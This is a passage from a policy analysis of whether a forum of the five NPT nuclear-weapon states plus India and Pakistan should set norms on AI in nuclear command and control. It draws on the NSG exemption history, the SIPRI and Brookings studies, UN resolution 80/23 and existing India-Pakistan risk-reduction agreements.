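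The exemption gave India much of what it had wanted from recognition, though it did not make India a nuclear-weapon State or place it under a legal duty to disarm. The Informal Group on RGAP 88 (2011), a panel set up by India's prime minister to revive a 1988 disarmament plan, said that India had "successfully ended the apartheid in international civil nuclear commerce" and kept its freedom of action over its weapons. The same panel called India a "State with Nuclear Weapons", a term that reserves the NPT category of nuclear-weapon State for the five. At least some Indian experts, including former ambassadors, have therefore been comfortable with more modest wording than their government's.

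In 2008, under pressure from the United States, Pakistan dropped its objections to the American plan at the IAEA's Board of Governors. Khan writes that the Bush administration had privately assured Pakistan that it might get a similar deal. When it became clear after 2009 that it would not, Pakistan began to protest that the exemption was discriminatory and harmed its security. The security worry has some basis, since a country that can import uranium for its power stations can save its own for weapons.

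Khan connects this grievance with two later decisions. Pakistan blocked negotiations on fissile material, arguing that a treaty would freeze its stockpile at a disadvantage to India's. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 60 kilometres. His account shows the order of events better than their cause, because India's conventional superiority would have given Pakistan a reason to want short-range nuclear weapons even without the exemption.

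China has supplied Pakistan with civilian nuclear technology, although Pakistan is no more eligible under the ordinary rules than India was. Khan reports that Beijing justifies this by arguing that the exemption for India set a precedent and that China's cooperation with Pakistan began before China joined the NSG.

India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2016, and Pakistan followed. The NSG admits new members by consensus, and a meeting in Seoul that June ended without a decision. In December, Dawn reported that China and about half a dozen other members were blocking India, objecting that it had not signed the NPT. The United States and several other Western powers supported India.

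Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, drafted a compromise that set conditions for applicants outside the NPT, such as a strict separation of civilian and military facilities. It also proposed that whichever country joined first should promise not to block the other. Without that promise, India could have joined first and kept Pakistan out indefinitely. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that Pakistan would still be worse off, because India could claim to have met the conditions already, while Pakistan would need an exemption before it could trade. Neither country is known to have joined since.

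Pakistan would prefer the NSG to set the same written criteria for every applicant, so that no member could make an exception for a country it favours. But it has been wary of what it might have to give up in return. In autumn 2015, American news reports that Washington was considering a nuclear deal with Pakistan caused an uproar in both India and Pakistan. Khan found that many Pakistanis focused less on the recognition on offer than on the limits their country might have to accept. Pakistan was still complaining about exemptions in October 2025, when its acting UN representative addressed the First Committee, according to APP's *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*.

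This history is a reason not to start talks on AI with the five and India and leave Pakistan for later, as the five did with their fissile material talks in 2011. Pakistani officials would see a second such invitation as a repeat of the NSG exemption.

### What follows for a norm on AI

The five recognised nuclear powers have tied much of their work to the NPT's Review Conferences, from the glossary of 2015 to the three Western powers' 2022 promise of human control. Under Article VIII these are conferences of the parties to the treaty, so India and Pakistan, which are not parties, have no vote and cannot take part in the consensus. The treaty does not prevent any state from agreeing on rules for AI.

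The passage on human control would not have covered India or Pakistan even if the 2026 conference had kept it in the final document. Six months earlier, India had told the First Committee that the NPT's "outcome documents" did not bind it because it was not a party to the treaty. Indian and Pakistani officials would also have had no say in the wording.

Putting a norm in an NPT text could turn India against language it would otherwise accept. In October 2025 India told the First Committee that it shared the main objective of a resolution on nuclear disarmament, the complete elimination of nuclear weapons within a set time, but abstained because the resolution referred to the NPT and two other treaties. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists India and Pakistan among the states that requested votes on that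 resolution or on paragraphs of it. India opposed another resolution outright, objecting that it was "embedded in the NPT context". It voted for a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, a subject on which it had joined earlier international meetings.

A country can follow a norm without joining the related treaty. India has never signed the test-ban treaty, but Singh argued in 1998 that its testing moratorium already met the treaty's basic obligation. India or Pakistan could likewise promise unilaterally to keep nuclear decisions under human control. That promise would be harder to interpret than a moratorium. Other states can detect a nuclear explosion, but they would have to ask how an officer uses warning software because they cannot see it.

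The five can ask one another such questions in the P5 process, but India and Pakistan have no comparable forum. India has a particular difficulty with China, which, according to Sethi, refuses to discuss nuclear issues with it on the grounds that India is outside the NPT. China has nonetheless supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, so it evidently applies this objection selectively.

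India and Pakistan have some nuclear and military agreements with each other, and both belong to several of the larger bodies that deal with nuclear weapons. But none of the bodies they both belong to is limited to nuclear-armed states.

| Body or treaty | Purpose | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Limits the spread of nuclear weapons and commits its members to pursue disarmament | Absent | Absent |
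| NPT Review Conference | Assesses how the treaty is working | Not a party, so no vote | Not a party, so no vote |
| P5 process | Consultations among the five nuclear-weapon States | Absent | Absent |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Would ban all nuclear explosions; not in force | Absent | Absent |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Bans nuclear weapons for the states that join | Absent | Absent |
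| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Coordinates controls on nuclear exports | Absent; exempt since 2008 from the rule on safeguards | Absent |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Coordinates controls on missile exports | Member since 2016 | Absent |
| IAEA | Inspects civilian nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses | Member | Member |
| Conference on Disarmament | Negotiates disarmament treaties by consensus | Member | Member |
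| UN General Assembly, First Committee | Debates and votes on disarmament resolutions | Member | Member |

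## The case for a forum of seven

Advocates of a P5 plus two forum argue that several nuclear-armed states build up their arsenals in response to one another, so talks that leave any of them out address only part of the cause of the buildup. They also point out that a promise on AI by the five alone would not cover India and Pakistan, which fought each other in May 2025. Both arguments are sound but limited, and the first does not explain why the forum should have exactly seven members.

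### SIPRI's 2021 study

For the SIPRI study that used the name "P5+2", Saalman and Topychkanov interviewed military, nuclear, political and regional experts from China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, and brought them together in workshops. The two researchers wanted to know which confidence-building measures might still work in South Asia, where many experts were sceptical of new efforts because earlier ones had stalled.

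They sorted 28 proposals by viability, rating six "more viable", 14 "moderately viable" and eight "less viable". The six included a forum on regional and global strategic stability and multilateral consultations on AI and nuclear risk. They warned that the forum would need a new platform because India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, but saw unofficial interest in P5+2 talks as a point in its favour.

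The label "more viable" is weaker than it sounds. Saalman and Topychkanov ranked the proposals themselves and did not order them within each group. Most of the six had precedents in Track 2 talks, which shows that experts have been willing to discuss them but is little evidence that governments would be. The study also drew on no experts from France or the United Kingdom, though both would have seats in the forum.

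The study's findings on smaller formats lend more support to the advocates' case. It found nuclear talks between China, India and Pakistan alone only moderately viable, because China does not want to be caught between the other two. Saalman and Topychkanov suggested starting such talks unofficially and adding the United States, Russia or both. The least viable proposals included a regional ban on short-range nuclear weapons and exchanges between officers serving in the Indian and Pakistani nuclear command centres. A large forum limited to discussion may therefore be easier to start than a small one that involves restraint or access.

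### A chain of rivalries

The main argument for a larger forum is that India's and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programmes are linked to those of China and the United States. *The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017), a Brookings Institution report, describes a chain that links the United States to China, China to India, and India to Pakistan. China builds weapons that could survive an American attack and strike back. India plans for China as well as Pakistan, so it needs more weapons than it would against Pakistan alone, and Pakistan then responds to India.

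Each country's restraint depends on another's. Pakistan is unlikely to limit its weapons unless India does too. India is reluctant to accept limits with Pakistan that would leave it weaker against China, and China resists limits while the United States keeps improving forces that worry China. An agreement between any two of these countries can therefore fail because of a third that is not part of it.

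The report came out of a 15-month project that held workshops in Beijing, Doha and Washington in 2016. The participants were scholars and former senior officials from the four countries, speaking for themselves. They included Khalid Kidwai, who had run Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division for over 15 years, and Ajit Bhavnani, who had led India's Strategic Forces Command in its early years. These men knew how their countries' nuclear forces worked and found it useful to discuss them in a group of four.

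Others have reached similar conclusions. A Russian expert told Saalman and Topychkanov of a "cascade security dilemma" that runs from the United States to Pakistan. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), which works on nuclear disarmament, argues in *The Nuclear Chain Binding China, India, and Pakistan in a Tight Embrace* that arms control between pairs of states no longer fits such relationships. Chatham House (2026) cites an estimate that China's arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025. On the cascade argument, that growth should eventually lead India, and then Pakistan, to build more.

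But the chain explains only part of the rivalry. *Introduction* (Thakur, Shetty and Sidhu, 2022), which opens a collection of articles on China, India and Pakistan, reports that Toby Dalton thinks nuclear competition could remain mainly between India and Pakistan, that Rakesh Sood finds some links in such chains tighter than others, but that Jingdong Yuan argues nobody can properly examine the three countries without considering the United States. Einhorn and Sidhu themselves name old conflicts, mistrust and domestic pressure among the obstacles to restraint. The dispute over Kashmir would remain even if the United States dismantled its missile defences.

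### Which links AI affects

AI probably has its strongest effect at the American end. Zhao Tong, a scholar in Beijing, wrote in a paper for the Brookings project that China feared for its ability to retaliate and worried most about American missile defences and fast conventional missiles, followed closely by cyberattacks. Software that found Chinese launchers faster or improved missile interception would add to these fears. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems.

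There is less evidence for the other two links. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume of essays on South Asia that he edited for SIPRI, Topychkanov (2020) notes that India must take account of AI in China's military build-up. Sahar Khan (2026), an independent analyst, argues that AI in the conventional forces of India and Pakistan is already changing how a conflict between them might escalate.

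AI could also pass pressure from one country to the next by shortening the time for decisions. Zhao reported that some Chinese scholars wanted their country to be ready to launch on warning because they feared American conventional strikes. The government had rejected the idea, but by 2021 Saalman and Topychkanov thought China might be moving towards it. If it did, India would have more reason to use software to speed up its own warning and decisions, and Pakistan might follow. This sequence is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is happening.

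Faulty Pakistani warning software could falsely report an Indian attack whatever China or the United States did. India could also promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions without waiting for China to limit its arsenal, because the promise would not reduce India's forces. The strategic chain linking these four countries is therefore a better argument for talks about AI that threatens other countries' nuclear forces than for a pledge of human control.

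### Three, four, five or seven

The chain has four members. Einhorn and Sidhu say Russia might well have been a fifth, but they left it out to keep the project manageable and to avoid the difficult relations between Moscow and Washington. There is also a case for three members. Feroz Khan (2021), in *Trilateral Strategic Confidence Building Measures in Southern Asia*, starts from the place where China, India and Pakistan meet, and warns that a crisis between India and either neighbour could escalate to nuclear war. Several contributors to Topychkanov's volume also wanted a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine that would include AI.

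However, the three countries are closely tied to outside powers. *Enhancing Strategic Stability in Southern Asia* (United States Institute of Peace, 2022) describes how competition between China and the United States reaches the region through closer ties between China and Pakistan and between the United States and India. India would have reason to object to a forum of three, because it would include Pakistan's most powerful partner and leave out India's.

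None of this is a reason to include France or the United Kingdom, since neither is part of the chain. But the participants in the Brookings project agreed by consensus that their governments should consider an official or unofficial dialogue among the same seven states, covering stability, confidence-building and arms control. They listed the countries by name, four years before SIPRI's study used the label "P5 plus two". They also recommended that the seven jointly promise not to test nuclear weapons.

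The recommendation gives no reason for including France and the United Kingdom. One practical reason is that the five already meet, so governments could add two members without asking anyone to leave. A forum of four would also lack Russia, which has the largest stockpile of the seven. On AI, France and the United Kingdom have already promised human control. The drawback is that two more governments could block a decision if the forum worked by consensus, as the P5 process does.

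### What India and Pakistan would bring and gain

India and Pakistan hold few of the seven states' warheads, but they are neighbours that have fought each other recently, so their absence from a pledge by the five would matter more than their warhead count suggests. A forum would also let India and Pakistan ask what the other states meant by a promise of human control, and answer questions about their own promises.

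In SIPRI's workshops, Indian, Pakistani and American experts agreed that cyberattacks on NC3 were a significant long-term threat, and Saalman and Topychkanov reported that Russian experts were worried too. An American participant warned that such attacks would be especially dangerous if combined with conventional strikes on nuclear forces. A Pakistani expert said that the lack of information about India's and Pakistan's command systems made it hard to design confidence-building measures. An Indian expert thought international forums could set benchmarks for understanding the threat, and another Pakistani expert hoped that agreements and notification of attacks might follow.

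This is a better basis for talks than a general wish for stability, because each government has its own reason to protect its command system. But a government may want both to keep its own system safe and to be able to disrupt its rival's. The experts' agreement shows that they fear such attacks, not that their governments would give up the means to carry them out.

Advocates also argue that India and Pakistan could learn from the five's practices, such as explaining doctrines and agreeing on terms. According to Countryman, Russian and Western nuclear officials have had no meaningful contact outside the P5 meetings, and some attendees say the experts often discuss the substance in more depth than their seniors do. A quiet forum of experts that can survive very bad relations would suit India and Pakistan well.

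The five have much less to teach India and Pakistan about AI. In January 2022 Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, proposed that the P5 process take up AI and other emerging technologies (The Japan Times, 2022). Three years later the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, wrote that the process did not cover the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The seven would be starting almost together, so India and Pakistan might at least avoid having to accept rules that the five had already written.

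States can also share some safety practices without a forum. In May 2026 American and Pakistani experts and officials held their second online workshop on fail-safe reviews, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The Pakistanis could discuss the method without revealing what such a review might find. Members of a forum of seven could likewise discuss how they test warning software without revealing the results, and Indian and Pakistani experts would hear the same explanations.

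The forum could start small, with people who do not yet hold senior posts. Spilman, Cervasio and Repussard (2023), in *Exploring Nuclear Risk Reduction Pathways in Southern Asia through Nuclear Responsibilities*, suggest opening the P5's network of young professionals to Indians and Pakistanis as a "P5 + 2 Young Professionals Network". Their report for the British think tank BASIC followed a meeting of experts and officials from eight countries, including India, Pakistan and the United States but not China. They concede that the NPT might make even this step politically difficult.

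### An agenda from definitions to crisis links

There is no known published agenda on AI and NC3 for the seven. One can be drawn from proposals for smaller groups, starting with steps that require little openness and ending with those that require permanent staff and equipment. The table separates what named people have proposed from inferences about the extensions a forum of seven would need.

| Step | Closest proposal or precedent | Extension with no known proponent |
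|---|---|---|
| Common terms | The five wrote a nuclear glossary for themselves | A glossary for AI in NC3, written by all seven |
| National statements on human control | Paul Dean of the US State Department invited China and Russia to make one in 2024 | The same request to India and Pakistan |
| No attacks on NC3 | Einhorn and Sidhu's participants asked four states to consider ruling out cyberattacks | All seven states, and attacks that use AI |
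| Notice of incidents | Einhorn and Sidhu's participants proposed notice of serious cyberattacks and nuclear accidents among four states | All seven states, and failures of AI in NC3 |
| Shared crisis links | Spilman and colleagues proposed a permanent secretariat for India, Pakistan and perhaps China | A link that connects all seven |

Su and colleagues found little clarity about national positions or the meaning of phrases such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". The seven could begin with a shared glossary that records what each government means by these phrases, including where they disagree. They could do this without revealing how their systems work. The glossary could take years, as the P5's did, but it would help with every later step.

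**National statements.** Each government would then say in its own words which nuclear decisions it reserves for people. Separate statements may suit South Asia better than a joint one. An Indian military expert told Saalman and Topychkanov that both countries avoid formal declarations because of the criticism they attract at home. Their positions are not far apart, as neither has signalled support for autonomous nuclear decision-making, according to Sahar Khan in APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*. India argued in UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2025 that human judgement was essential, according to SIPRI (2026), though it has not endorsed the declarations from the separate REAIM summits on responsible military AI.

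The seven would pledge not to disrupt one another's nuclear command systems through computer networks or with AI, for example by feeding false data to warning software. The Brookings participants wanted the four states to "agree" not to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in peacetime, but only to "consider" sparing nuclear command and control. The pledge would limit how states use technology, which most experts in SIPRI's workshops thought more realistic than limiting its development.

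The 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations is a partial model for a pledge on NC3. Every 1 January they exchange the latitude and longitude of the sites, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan*, and Spilman and colleagues report that they have kept this up however bad relations were. But a list of command posts would show an attacker what to target, so a pledge on NC3 would have to do without one. A government would also find it hard to tell whether an intruder in its networks was there to spy or to prepare an attack.

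The seven governments could agree to tell one another if a cyberattack or software fault had affected their nuclear command systems in a way that the others might misread. India and Pakistan have had an agreement on nuclear accidents since 2007, which the Brookings participants wanted to extend to China and the United States. An AI failure would be harder to report, because doing so would reveal a weakness when a rival might exploit it. The seven could start with incidents that are over or that outsiders have already noticed.

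Shared crisis links work only if a message about an incident reaches someone who believes it. India and Pakistan already have hotlines, but Spilman and colleagues found that they rarely use their formal channels and share little through them in a crisis. Saalman and Topychkanov add that a hotline has limited value if nobody at the other end has the authority to act. Spilman and colleagues therefore proposed a secretariat with permanent staff and rotating officials from foreign ministries, defence ministries and intelligence services, who would get to know one another before a crisis. Their model is the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up to handle disputes over their 1972 arms treaties. It met at least twice a year.

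A single link for seven countries would be slower and leak more easily than a line between two. The forum would do better to agree on a common format for messages about AI and cyber incidents, and let pairs of governments send them over their own lines. The United States added cybersecurity to the work of its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2013, so existing centres can take on new subjects.

SIPRI's ratings fit this order fairly well. It rated consultations on AI as more viable, and Indian-Pakistani hotlines and forums on cyberattacks against NC3 as moderately viable. But the order reflects how much openness and organisation each step needs, and a general might rank the steps differently. A promise not to attack NC3 requires no new office, but it could mean giving up a weapon that a military has spent years preparing. The military would give up much less by sending a notice about a past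 accident.

### Seven states or nine

Neither the Brookings recommendation nor SIPRI's study explains why its forum would exclude Israel and North Korea. The reasons Berger found for leaving them out of the fissile material talks would still apply.

The NPT gives another reason to treat North Korea differently. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they broke no promise under it by building nuclear weapons. North Korea joined as a state without nuclear weapons and later announced its withdrawal, and Thakur and colleagues note that its legal status is still in dispute. A rule admitting only states that openly have nuclear weapons and did not first promise to forgo them would produce seven members. This rule is less arbitrary than a list of names, though no advocate is known to have stated it.

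The chain argument, however, favours including North Korea. The American paper for the Brookings project said that Washington must defend itself and its allies for as long as North Korea has nuclear weapons. China objected when South Korea chose to host an American missile defence system, which it saw as a sign that Seoul was siding with Washington. North Korea's weapons therefore help to justify American defences to which China responds, and this can in turn affect India and Pakistan. A forum meant to include every state driving the build-up would have to invite North Korea before France or the United Kingdom. Israel has no comparable place in the chain.

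Spilman and colleagues avoid the choice by proposing different groups for different purposes. Their network of young professionals would have seven countries, but the wider risk reduction regime they want would include all nuclear-armed states and others without nuclear weapons. The same division would suit AI. Seven governments could compare terms and practices in private, since including North Korea might keep others away. Any statement on human control from those talks should be open to all nine nuclear-armed states, because a machine that launched Israeli or North Korean weapons would be as dangerous as one that launched Pakistan's.

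## The case for keeping to the five or using other forums

States could agree a norm on AI in nuclear command and control without a forum of seven. The five could repair the P5 process before admitting anyone new, governments could use forums open to every state, or India and Pakistan could deal with each other directly. Experts who favour these routes rarely discuss P5 plus two, and its advocates have not answered them point by point, so the advocates' likely replies have to be inferred from the wider case for a forum of seven.

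### Mending the P5 process first

The P5 process is working poorly. Undersecretaries and deputy foreign ministers of the five last met in December 2021. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Countryman writes, the five have met less often, sent officials two ranks lower, and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. The process works by consensus, and he says that arguments over dates, venues, agendas and rank have long served as excuses for avoiding more serious talks. Adding India and Pakistan would mean more such arguments. Pakistan's long block on the fissile material talks in Geneva shows how much one government can hold up under a consensus rule.

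Before Britain took the chair in 2025, Countryman proposed as a remedy that the group meet far more often, nine or ten times a year. Each meeting would have one main topic, no government could veto the agenda, and there would be no pressure to end with a joint statement. British ambassadors in Geneva and Vienna could also host monthly lunches for their counterparts. Britain would invite the undersecretaries back near the end of its term.

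AI in nuclear command was one of his topics. He wanted all five to adopt and then implement the principle that Biden and Xi had endorsed in Lima, that humans must stay in the loop on nuclear use. He also wanted each to carry out a fail-safe review by a common procedure and publish the results. France and Britain already accepted the principle, which left only Russia. This is a good reason to start with the five, because their joint pledge needs only Russia's agreement, while a pledge by the seven would also need India's and Pakistan's.

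Britain did not follow his schedule and reported only two meetings to the 2026 Review Conference. Sahil Shah offers an explanation in *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), published by the European Leadership Network, a think tank on European security. He writes that the Western members' refusal to do "business as usual" with Russia made Britain cautious about widening the agenda or inviting more senior officials.

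Shah also expects less of the process than Countryman does. He describes it as a forum for consulting, and thinks using it to negotiate would overload it and damage the practical work it can do. Even that work has been limited. On risk reduction, the five have mostly described what each sees as the sources of risk. On doctrine, they give formal presentations that do little to test whether the others have understood. They have no structured work on AI, although militaries already use it to process intelligence and support decisions.

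To fix this, Shah proposes that the five include technologists in their delegations and perhaps set up a working group on AI for the next five-year review cycle. The group would study how AI changes a crisis and set common minimum standards, including for human control. Some of his other suggestions would suit AI too. In one exercise, a state would describe its understanding of another state's doctrine, and the other state would correct any mistakes. Officials could do the same for warning software, and might uncover a dangerous misunderstanding without sharing technical details.

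The minimum standards are the hardest part of the plan. Shah wants the five to describe their practices rather than set rules, but a minimum standard is a rule, and agreeing on one would come close to negotiating. He reports that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, has resisted new measures to reduce risk, though both have recently been willing to discuss specific tools.

A more basic objection is that AI may not belong in high-level nuclear talks at all, whoever attends. Rand, a researcher at Stanford University, wrote *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (2024) after a meeting in Geneva to prepare for the Review Conference, where almost everyone seemed to want more discussion of AI. Many hoped that a shared worry would revive diplomacy, but Rand feared that governments would tie AI to their existing quarrels.

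In her example, a state might refuse to discuss AI in its command system unless its rivals first cut the missiles that threaten its ability to retaliate, since those missiles are why it wants faster decisions. The rivals would probably refuse, and both AI and missiles would become harder to deal with. Russia has already linked arms control with the United States to the war in Ukraine in this way. Rand also worried that vague talk about AI would encourage exaggerated beliefs about what it can do, and so contribute to an arms race.

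She would prefer a separate forum on narrow technical questions that includes AI specialists. It could begin with the use of AI to analyse satellite images for verification, and leave nuclear command and control for later. The participants would agree on terms and on ways to test systems, and diplomats could then take their findings into the P5 process. Her model is the group of governmental experts that has discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms. She admits that this group has failed to agree even on what an autonomous weapon is.

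Later events have only partly supported her. Three months after her article appeared, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though China had already broken off arms control talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Governments can evidently keep AI separate from their other disputes, at least when the promise is short and requires little of them. But a similar promise was dropped during drafting at the 2026 Review Conference, where delegations had many other issues to bargain over.

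Advocates of a forum of seven could reply that if the five go first, India and Pakistan may never be included. The P5 process has been in this state since 2022, and India and Pakistan have fought each other in that time. Neither Countryman nor Shah sets a test for when the process would be ready to grow. Shah's exercises would also work with seven participants, and might be more useful to India and Pakistan, which have no equivalent, than to the five, which have explained their doctrines to one another since 2009. Rand's technical forum would be new, so its founders would have to choose its members and would have no obvious reason to stop at five.

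Consensus is also less of a problem in a forum that only compares terms and practices, because there is no joint text to block, though a government can still reject a date or a venue.

On the pledge itself, the case for starting with the five is stronger. The pledge lacks Russia's agreement, and including India and Pakistan would not obviously make Moscow more willing to give it. But if Russia objects mainly to signing a text that Western states wrote, it might find one that India had helped to draft easier to accept.

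### Forums open to all

A nuclear war would harm countries that have no nuclear weapons, so they have a claim to help set the rules. In the UN General Assembly, each of them has one vote, as do India and Pakistan, and nobody has to decide those two countries' status under the NPT.

Mexico used the Assembly in this way in 2025. It began consultations in July on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, and assured the First Committee that the text would create no new body and cost nothing, according to an automatically generated transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December.

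The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs. The first demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. The second urges nuclear-weapon States to publish policies that explain how they will implement this and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform relevant forums voluntarily, as far as national security allows. The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026.

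The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands". It goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the resolution's first paragraph applies to the whole command system, including warning and communications. The second paragraph asks "nuclear-weapon States" to publish their policies. India calls itself one, but the NPT uses the term only for the five, so under the treaty's definition the request does not cover India or Pakistan.

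The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. India, Pakistan and China, the remaining nuclear-armed states, abstained, so no state with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

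India published its reasons, and Russia's are in the transcript of the October debate. France spoke on behalf of Britain, the United States and itself. For these three countries, as well as China and Pakistan, the table uses a summary from *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* by Mennesson and Harjani (2026), two researchers at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore.

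| State | Vote | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The initiative was premature, key terms had no agreed definition, and the subject belonged with wider questions of strategic stability |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other nuclear-weapon States |
| India | Abstained | Key concepts needed more discussion, AI might improve NC3, and states should not stigmatise a whole technology |
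| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose |

None of these reasons is an argument for letting machines decide. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN said in the same statement that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans", and India's foreign secretary repeated this at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, attributes the abstention to a concern that the resolution neglected the security of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Ballawar once worked with India's foreign ministry and may know its thinking, but the official explanation does not mention this concern.

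The complaint about benefits has some merit. The resolution mentions AI's potential to help verify disarmament and reduce risk, but does not say that better warning software might prevent a mistaken launch. Some friendlier governments raised similar concerns. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more on how AI might make nuclear war less likely, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). At the same meeting, Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support it.

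Supporters of the UN route can answer that a norm does not need the nuclear powers' consent at the start. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that four of the five opposed even a non-binding text because they expected it to put pressure on them. The subject can now return to the Assembly, where governments that refuse to explain their policies will have to keep doing so in public. Some states tried to prevent its return. Reaching Critical Will lists a separate vote on whether to put the subject on the 2026 agenda, which passed by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

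On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for a broader resolution on military AI that arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for all states. China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so they seem more willing to discuss military AI in general than AI in their nuclear forces. Russia and the United States voted against it. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but said this one risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

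Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at the REAIM summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The summits produce voluntary texts, which India has not endorsed. The Seoul text included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that closely followed the Western powers' 2022 promise, but China did not endorse the text. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the final text from A Coruña.

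The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, is also voluntary. An early version contained the sentence on nuclear weapons, but the final version did not. France and the United Kingdom have endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia, India and Pakistan have not. The summits and the declaration would therefore be of little help to a government that wanted all seven states in one agreement.

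The strongest reply from advocates of a seven-state forum is that the states with the weapons have not accepted the UN text. A large assembly can declare that humans must stay in control, but it is a poor place to work out what an officer should do when warning software reports an attack. Switzerland supported the resolution but said it did not address what human control of nuclear weapons requires or clearly set out how the follow-up should proceed. Russia and India complained that basic terms were undefined. The seven governments could start on a shared glossary without a vote.

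Russia seemed to ask for a smaller forum when its representative said that such discussions should take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential", a phrase that includes India and Pakistan. This is weak evidence of support for a group of seven, because the quotation comes from a machine transcript of an interpreted speech and does not mention such a group. Russia also wanted to discuss AI together with strategic stability as a whole, which could lead to the bargaining that Rand warned about.

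The two routes are compatible. The resolution's third paragraph calls for work in "multilateral and regional forums" as well as in UN bodies, so the seven governments could agree on terms among themselves and report to the Assembly. States without nuclear weapons would at least learn what the seven meant by human control, though they would have no part in defining it.

### Leaving it to India and Pakistan

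The last alternative is for India and Pakistan to deal with the matter themselves. They share a border, and two governments can agree more easily than seven. They have also negotiated on nuclear matters before. In February 1999, within a year of their nuclear tests, they signed a memorandum in Lahore that set out a framework for nuclear talks. The Kargil conflict later that year and a military standoff in 2001 and 2002 stopped progress, but the talks resumed in 2004. In about four years, roughly as long as the five took to write a glossary, the talks produced three measures.

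The table draws mainly on the Stimson Center's 2024 assessment of these measures.

| Measure | What it requires | Record to 2024 | AI, drones and cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on nuclear installations, 1988 | No action aimed at damaging the other's sites, and a yearly exchange of their locations | Lists exchanged every year since 1992, though they are incomplete | Does not name them, but "any action" could include a drone strike or cyberattack |
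| Lahore memorandum, 1999 | Talks on nuclear risks and confidence-building | Stalled by later crises | No specific rules |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline, 2004 | A direct line for urgent contact | No known use in a crisis | Could carry a message about any of them |
| Notice of missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice before the launch window for a ballistic missile test | Usually kept, with gaps for short-range missiles and an Indian submarine-launched missile in 2016 | Excludes cruise missiles |
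| Agreement on nuclear weapons accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of an accident that risks fallout or nuclear war | Never tested by a known accident | Would cover an AI failure only if it led to such an accident |

The 2005 agreement's exclusion of cruise missiles has already mattered. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The agreement did not apply, and the Indian foreign secretary did not call his Pakistani counterpart. Notice of cruise missile tests would not have prevented the accident, but India could have used the two governments' existing telephone line to tell Pakistan within minutes that the launch was accidental.

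At least some of these arrangements survived the fighting of May 2025. A separate hotline connects the two armies' directors general of military operations, who used it on 10 May to arrange the ceasefire. The governments exchanged their lists of nuclear installations again on 1 January 2026. It is less clear whether they still follow the agreements on missile notices and accidents. Neither agreement provides for monitoring or regular review, so one government could neglect its obligations without the other being able to prove it.

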